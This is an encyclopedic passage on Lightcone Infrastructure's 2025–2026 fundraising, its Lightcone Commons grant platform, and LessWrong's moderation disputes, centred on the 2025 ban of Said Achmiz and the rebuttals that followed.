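In December 2025 Habryka asked for donations again, when Lightcone had less than a month of money left. He needed about $2 million to carry on as before and hoped for $3 million. With only $1.4 million, Lightcone would survive by mortgaging the neighboring property. With less than that, he expected to shut Lightcone down and start selling Lighthaven. He promised that LessWrong's content would end up somewhere suitable, but doubted that he would want to run the site on a much smaller budget. LessWrong cost a little over $1 million a year, but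 its future depended on the finances of Lightcone as a whole, whose expenses were several times larger.

By June 2026, the donation page for Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 raised toward a $2 million goal. This was just above the amount Lightcone needed to survive, and the organization stayed open. The total is probably an undercount, since donors in Germany, Switzerland and Britain had other ways to give and some people gave directly.

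### Arguments over donating

Mikhail Samin, who had once donated to Lightcone, argued against doing so in *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure* (2025). He published it at the start of Inkhaven, which he was attending.

Samin's first complaint was about Lighthaven's customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken at an event there. Habryka told Samin that he would also rent the campus to AI companies recruiting staff to make their systems more capable, perhaps at a higher price as a kind of tax. Samin's friends had donated because they thought the campus existed to help humanity survive AI, and some regretted it when they heard this. Lighthaven's website describes the venue as a place for improving humanity's long-term trajectory, so their surprise is understandable.

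The second was personal. Samin had told Habryka about another group's plans, hoping the two would cooperate, and afterward asked him not to use the information against that group. Habryka refused, saying that he would not make the information public but would take it into account, and that anyone who wants confidentiality has to ask beforehand. In his view, accepting information that can only be used for other people's benefit is close to the root of corruption. Samin thought a trustworthy person would have honored the request anyway. Samin did not name the group or describe its plans, and readers on the EA Forum complained that they could not judge the case without those details.

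Samin also said a friend worried that Habryka, who has administrator access to LessWrong, could read users' private messages. Samin did not allege that Habryka had done so. He asked Lightcone to adopt a policy on when staff may look at messages and unpublished drafts, and to promise to follow it. This seems his strongest request, because it would take little effort and would limit a power that users otherwise have to trust staff not to abuse.

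Samin was less convincing on costs. He thought that keeping the site running, moderated and even improving should not take many hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, especially with volunteers and cheaper engineers. The original LessWrong was run in roughly that way, and its voting system stayed broken for more than two years, though that doesn't prove the present budget is right.

Rose had given a more favorable assessment a year earlier. Open Philanthropy had surveyed people it thought were doing promising work on catastrophic risks, about 200 in 2020 and 350 in 2023, and asked what had influenced their careers. Rose concluded from the answers that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had been strongly positive, and that people who share Lightcone's goals could reasonably consider it one of their best options for giving.

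Rose also listed reasons for caution. The survey reached people these institutions had already helped, so it was poor at detecting harm. Users write most of a forum's valuable content, so extra money may achieve much less than the first million did. Rose guessed that returns fell off perhaps three to ten times more steeply than for many other grantees, but called the number very made-up. Rose had no strong view on Lighthaven or the other projects.

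Other donors disagreed about which half of Lightcone was worth paying for. One would gladly have funded Lighthaven but doubted that LessWrong did more good than independent blogs, and wanted the organization split up. Another valued LessWrong immensely but worried that more features would make it worse, and asked whether people could donate to each part separately.

### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone had been helping other people give money away for years before it ran its own funding round in 2023. With the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), it built the S-Process, software that combines several evaluators' judgments into a list of grants. *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* (2023) announced Lightcone's own round, with Tallinn as the primary funder. According to SFF, the grants recommended through the round totaled $9.62 million.

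In July 2026 Habryka opened this kind of system to a wider group of donors, as he explained in *Lightcone Commons* (2026). Each funder ranks the projects it wants to support, or evaluators whose judgment it trusts, and states how far down the list its money should go. When two funders want to fund the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets.

Suppose one funder has $3 million and will fund a project until its total reaches $100,000, while another has $1 million and will fund it until the total reaches $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so they pay $75,000 and $25,000. The second funder then covers the last $50,000 alone, and each has paid $75,000.

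Funders keep control of their money and cannot veto each other's grants. Habryka mostly controls who takes part. Unless a funder brings its own evaluator, he personally selects the evaluators, who recommend grants and earn 2 percent of the money they direct. He can also remove a funder if funders keep changing their allocations in response to one another, though he thinks this is very unlikely.

Lightcone charges a further 3 percent, with discounts for large donors. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, which would bring in $450,000 to $750,000 at the full rate. Four such rounds a year could bring in about as much as Lightcone had been asking donors for, before the cost of running the service. By November 2026 Lightcone Commons had decided its first grants. That year Lightcone and Manifund also set up a 12-week program in Berkeley that puts money into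 startups.

If the platform succeeds, LessWrong's owner will depend less on annual appeals to its readers, but it will still depend on rich donors. Tallinn was one of the biggest funders in the first round, and so was Moskovitz, whose foundation had stopped paying for LessWrong.

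## Moderation disputes and the head moderator's authority, 2017–2026

When Habryka's team rebuilt LessWrong, it let its own staff warn, limit or ban anyone, and let authors control the comments under their own posts. One commenter, Said Achmiz, tested this arrangement for eight years. In August 2025 Habryka banned him for three years. *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025) explains the decision in about 9,000 words. LessWrong's leaders had become more willing to explain themselves since 2010, when Yudkowsky removed Roko's post with an insult and had no rule to cite. Zack M. Davis, a friend of Achmiz who has written more than 100 posts for the site, replied in May 2026 with *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* (2026), which is twice as long as Habryka's post.

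### Authors as moderators

In 2018 the team announced that authors with enough karma could ban users from commenting on their posts. Davis gives the thresholds as 50 karma for personal blog posts and 2,000 for frontpage posts. Authors can also delete comments and write guidelines for commenters. Arnold called the idea an "archipelago". Each author's posts would be an island with its own rules, so people who disagreed about how to argue could still share a website.

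The risk is that authors will ban the people most likely to find their mistakes. Wei Dai, a longtime user who has worked in cryptography and decision theory, saw this mainly as a problem for readers. A lack of criticism is some evidence that a post is sound, but readers can't tell whether the author has banned the main critics.

When Dai raised this in 2023, someone replied that if a criticism is important, a person who isn't banned will probably think of it too. In Dai's experience, though, finding a flaw in a new cryptographic idea often took hundreds of hours, and he had needed months or years to find the problems in his own decision theory. He argued that banning the few people motivated to look that hard could greatly reduce the chance that anyone finds the flaw. He suggested letting authors collapse a critic's comments instead, which readers could still open. In July 2025 he argued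 against author bans again, in a thread that grew to about 61,000 words.

Arnold had set out the moderators' defense in 2023, in comments that Habryka's announcement reprints. He argued that authors will not keep writing unless they enjoy the site. He also said that many users are unbearable to some people but fine to others, so banning them everywhere would be excessive, and that a banned critic can still write their own post. However, he leaned toward requiring authors to let everyone comment on posts that try to change the whole site's norms.

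This shows that critics can still speak, but it doesn't solve Dai's problem, because readers of the original post have no way of knowing that a rebuttal exists elsewhere.

### Warnings to Achmiz, and the 2023 ruling

Achmiz has commented on LessWrong since 2010. He worked on GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to the site, and on a website that hosts the Sequences. Pace wrote in 2023 that nobody outside MIRI and Lightcone had done more to keep LessWrong and the Sequences alive. Achmiz's best-known comments ask an author for a definition or an example, sometimes with just the word "Examples?"

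The relaunched site's moderators first warned him in 2017, after he wrote that a discussion technique's origin at CFAR counted against it, and asked him to be more tactful. He answered that tact would take more effort than the site was worth to him, but he kept commenting as before. In 2018 Pace gave him an official warning for asking authors to do a lot of explaining while doing little himself, and said a second warning would bring a one-month suspension.

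The 2023 dispute set Achmiz against Duncan Sabien, one of the forum's most successful authors. Sabien had published rules for rational discussion, which the moderators were considering as a basis for site norms. He had also barred some of his critics from commenting on his posts. Achmiz attacked proposed norms such as "don't ask people for examples of their claims", and later confirmed that he meant Sabien. Sabien did not oppose asking for examples, but he objected to people who did little else and left all the work of understanding to the author. Achmiz also said that Sabien had banned people for disagreeing with him. Sabien responded at length in the comments and published an essay, *Killing Socrates*, about critics who ruin collaborative discussion. The essay didn't name Achmiz, but readers recognized him, and Achmiz could not reply on the post.

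Arnold suspended both men until they reached an agreement with the moderators, but allowed each of them two comments in the meantime. They could credibly change their behavior, accept a technical limit on their participation, or stop commenting on other people's posts. He said both followed explicit rules honorably but were trying to be good citizens of a different country from the one the team wanted.

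He also explained why the moderators had found Achmiz so hard to deal with. If moderators rate bad behavior from 0 to 10 and act at 3, someone whose comments keep scoring 2.5 or 2.9 never triggers a response, though the total harm may be large. If another user then objects to the whole pattern, the objection looks out of proportion to the comment that set it off. Arnold thought this had partly happened to Sabien, whose complaint he considered somewhat vindicated.

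Sabien received a warning after a week's suspension, and said he felt fairly treated. Arnold limited Achmiz to three comments per post per week for three months. Arnold thought Achmiz's first comments on a post were usually worthwhile but the long arguments afterward did damage, so he meant the limit to reduce those arguments. Habryka had suggested instead offering Achmiz between $10,000 and $100,000 to change how he commented or to comment less. The moderators had already spent about two and a half weeks of staff time on the case.

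### Habryka's case for the ban

According to Habryka, Achmiz behaved better for a few months and then returned to his old habits. In July 2025 an author banned him from commenting. Achmiz wrote about the ban on his own page, where, by Habryka's account, he and others called the author a coward.

Habryka feared that LessWrong might become like LinkedIn, where people protect one another's reputations and say nothing critical, or become a place for sneering, where people tear things down without saying exactly what is wrong. He accepted that Achmiz protected the site from the first danger, but thought Achmiz pushed it toward the second.

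Much of the argument was about how much work critical comments create for authors. Habryka guessed that answering a critical comment to readers' satisfaction takes about five times as long as writing it. At that rate, a critic who spends 20 minutes asking ten questions creates 100 minutes of work for the author. The critic can leave at any point without looking bad, while the author usually feels obliged to continue. Habryka compared this to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone disables a website by sending it more requests than it can handle. This kind of questioning works about equally well against good and bad posts.

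He also thought that Achmiz's questions implied judgments that Achmiz could later deny. A question would suggest that the author had been careless. When the author answered, Achmiz would call the answer inadequate. If the author asked what standard he was applying, Achmiz would say that he was only discussing the subject and had not judged anyone. In a university seminar, tone of voice and a shared memory of past meetings would expose someone who did this repeatedly, but most readers of a forum see only a single exchange.

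Habryka thought voting made this worse. Many people vote on the first comment in a thread, but about three replies down, almost all the remaining voters are moderators and a few very active users with powerful votes. An author may mistake their verdict for the opinion of the whole site. Habryka was less sure of this point because he had not checked who was voting, since moderators look at individual votes only when they investigate abuse.

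The severity of the penalty rested on an argument from the economics of crime. If an offender gains G from a breach and moderators catch it with probability p, a penalty F deters only if

p × F > G, or equivalently F > G / p

Habryka concluded that hidden aggression needs a much harsher penalty than open aggression because moderators catch it less often. The penalty has to exceed ten times the gain to deter breaches if moderators catch one in ten, but only about 1.1 times the gain if they catch nine in ten, as they might with open insults.

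The arithmetic is right, but it fits this case imperfectly. It assumes an offender who weighs gains against penalties, while Habryka allowed that Achmiz might be oblivious to how he came across. It also leaves out the risk of wrong verdicts. When hostility is hard to prove, people can easily see it where there is none, and a harsher penalty makes each wrong verdict more harmful.

Habryka considered author bans and found them insufficient. In 2020 Achmiz had written that readers should assume an author who ignores a simple request for clarification is ignorant. The moderators had told authors that they need not answer, but most people never saw this. The moderators had also encouraged authors to use their own bans, and Achmiz had then criticized those who did.

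Habryka wrote, as guidance for future cases, that users are partly responsible for what others consistently read into their comments, and that nobody should try to win by wearing opponents down. He added that people who build useful things for LessWrong get more leeway, as Achmiz had.

### Achmiz's reply

Habryka let Achmiz reply under the announcement for two weeks. Achmiz objected that Habryka had presented a disagreement about how to run a forum as a failure to learn. He argued that the seminar comparison works only if his questions were easy to answer, and he invited readers to count how often anyone had readily supplied the examples he asked for. This was a good test, and Habryka's announcement does not include such a count.

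Achmiz also disputed Habryka's claim that he had refused to do much intellectual work in a 2018 thread under a post by Benjamin Hoffman. He replied that he had written more than a dozen further comments there, almost 6,000 words in all. He proposed other remedies, including a way for users to ignore someone, sections with different standards of rigor, and explicit rules against particular kinds of comment.

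The two then argued about whether Achmiz had driven away leading authors, as Habryka claimed. Achmiz said that no such claim had ever turned out to be straightforwardly true. Habryka found a comment in which Sabien said he had published an essay elsewhere specifically because of Achmiz, and Achmiz accepted it as one example. Habryka also quoted two other authors who disliked Achmiz's comments, though neither had said that Achmiz made them leave.

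### Davis's rebuttal and the moderators' answers

Davis wanted to show that the ban contradicted LessWrong's purpose, though he did not expect to get it reversed. Habryka had endorsed the principle that "Every individual owns their own judgment of you", and had said that authors' anxiety about criticism would not change how the site treated it. He then banned someone largely because of how that person's criticism made authors feel. Davis argued that a forum can't force people to get their arguments right without commenters who point out mistakes, including small ones.

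Graves, writing as Vaniver, gave the main answer. He said he had never meant to refute the founding values, only to rank them somewhat differently. He thought correctness mattered, but so did whether people kept contributing. He argued that the Royal Society had advanced science partly because its members took manners seriously, and pointed out that Yudkowsky had argued in 2013 for deleting comments that discourage contributors. Davis replied that he was loyal to the ideals in Yudkowsky's early essays, whatever Yudkowsky said later.

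Habryka denied that hurt feelings were his reason at all. His announcement partly supports him, since much of it is about wasted effort and misleading votes. But it also describes authors who give up, feeling dejected and hated, so Davis had some basis for the emotional part. Graves answered the charge of contradiction reasonably well, though he conceded that the team weighs criticism against other goods, which is much of what Davis was complaining about.

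Davis also accused Habryka of breaking a promise. In 2017 Habryka had justified the relaunch with Salamon's argument that the community needed a single place for its conversation. In 2025 Habryka said he was comfortable ruling with few checks because people could easily go elsewhere. Davis thought that someone who inherits a shared institution owes its longtime members a place in it. He also thought Habryka could not call LessWrong an inheritance when that was useful and then call it a private website when someone objected.

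Salamon herself replied to Davis that Habryka's team deserved its authority and that any likely replacement would be worse. But she leaned slightly against the ban, because Achmiz had made her feel safer in some discussions. Her support for the team suggests that she did not think the promise had been broken, but it leaves Davis's inconsistency unresolved.

Davis was most convincing on the facts:

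- Habryka had named Scott Alexander among the authors whom Achmiz discouraged. Alexander told Davis that he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and could not remember any personal experience with him. Habryka said they had discussed Achmiz around 2019, and Alexander said he basically trusted him.
- Habryka had also named Jacob Falkovich, who wrote in 2018 that his negative impression of Achmiz had become entirely positive.
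- In the thread where Achmiz supposedly refused to do much work, Habryka himself had called one of his comments "a great comment".
- Achmiz had clarified his 2020 remark about authors' obligations on the same day, and in 2023 he told people to downvote and ignore any comment they thought was bad.

Graves's reply was about values and did not address these complaints. Habryka had already said he would have banned Achmiz even if no prominent author had complained, so the errors about Alexander and Falkovich matter less. That does not excuse the description of the 2018 thread, because Habryka's case rested on his own reading of such threads.

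That thread can also be read as evidence against Achmiz. He had opened it by quoting two seemingly conflicting passages from Hoffman's post, one of which mentioned time-travel stories, and adding only "Hm." Davis considered this a substantive point about using fiction as a model for teaching real skills. Another reader thought it was closer to telling someone who wants to "fill my car with gas" that the gas goes in the tank than to correcting a slip in a mathematical proof, which helps even if the proof still holds.

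Davis objected on practical grounds that author bans had already solved the problem. Eight users had banned Achmiz from their posts, and the bans worked. One commenter under Davis's essay had not known that authors could do this, so the moderators could have publicized it more. Sabien answered that Achmiz and Davis discouraged bans by publicly calling people cowards for them. Davis said this was arguably true of Achmiz but not of himself, and defended anyone's right to criticize a ban on their own page. Salamon suggested barring Achmiz from everyone's posts by default and letting authors readmit him. This would have spared authors from having to ban him publicly, and it seems a serious alternative to a site-wide ban.

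Finally, Davis doubted that users were free to dissent. Habryka had said they could write posts disagreeing with moderators. But when a user called Sting posted a question asking which top authors Achmiz had driven away, Habryka unlisted it and moved it into the comments on his announcement. He said he wanted to avoid arguing the case again in many separate posts. The question had 48 karma, so voters saw some value in it. Davis's criticism of this decision is fair, but the moderators left up his own essay, which had a positive score despite mostly critical comments.

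Nobody has measured whether the ban improved LessWrong. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, predicted that losing Achmiz would make the site about 5 percent less valuable to her. A year later she said its value had fallen, but she was unsure how much the ban had to do with it. Another user was commenting more now that Achmiz could no longer make him regret doing so.

### Who can overrule the head moderator

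In 2023, Davis asked what right the moderators had to restrict people who had been on the site before them. One moderator traced the team's authority to the users' choice of Graves, who had delegated to Habryka. The moderator added that Habryka had obtained Yudkowsky's agreement and that the team had a six-year record. The 2018 user vote did not cover rules for removing the site's leader.

Habryka calls the traditional system a "unilateral dictatorship" of the head admin. Before banning Achmiz, he considered appointing independent judges but decided against it. He thought good judges would be expensive and hard to find, and would have less reason to work hard than he did, since his salary and reputation depended on LessWrong. He also thought committees mostly exist to make decisions easier to defend, and he wanted users to be able to argue with the person responsible, who could change his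 mind on the spot.

Instead, he promised to wait at least a few days before banning an established contributor, encourage colleagues to publish their disagreements, make past decisions easier to find, and almost always let the accused respond on the site. These safeguards are useful, but he set them himself and could drop them.

A user who still disagrees can leave, preferably while saying so, or can try to have Habryka removed. He said a user could do this by persuading Yudkowsky to make someone else head moderator or by persuading Lightcone's board to replace him as chief executive. He admitted that the "exact social process for who can fire me" was less clear than he would like.

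The board's power is more solid than Yudkowsky's, because Lightcone employs the staff and runs the site. If Yudkowsky named a new head moderator and Lightcone refused to cooperate, that person would have the title but no access to the software. However, the board is somewhat close to Habryka, since one of its members, Graves, gave him the job and defended the ban.

Davis advised readers to treat LessWrong as they might treat Twitter under Elon Musk, using it because everyone else is there but giving its owners no intellectual authority. Salamon thought the site would work better if users saw its moderators as stewards of a shared project.

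### AI-written submissions

Even Davis supports the moderators when they keep out AI-written junk. The moderators publish a list of the posts they reject, and he thanked them and Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI text, for keeping such material away from readers.

Moderators sometimes discover only after publication that a post breaks LessWrong's policy on writing produced with language models. In those cases they have unlisted the post, so that people need a direct link to find it, but left it online because removing it would also hide the comments. In May 2026 Davis found 80 unlisted posts on the site and, using an AI model to help sort them, counted 11 that moderators had unlisted for breaking this policy.

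In the comments on his essay, Davis agreed that he had already accepted some censorship for the sake of quality, so the remaining question was where to set the threshold. He said he could not take seriously the idea that Achmiz fell below it.
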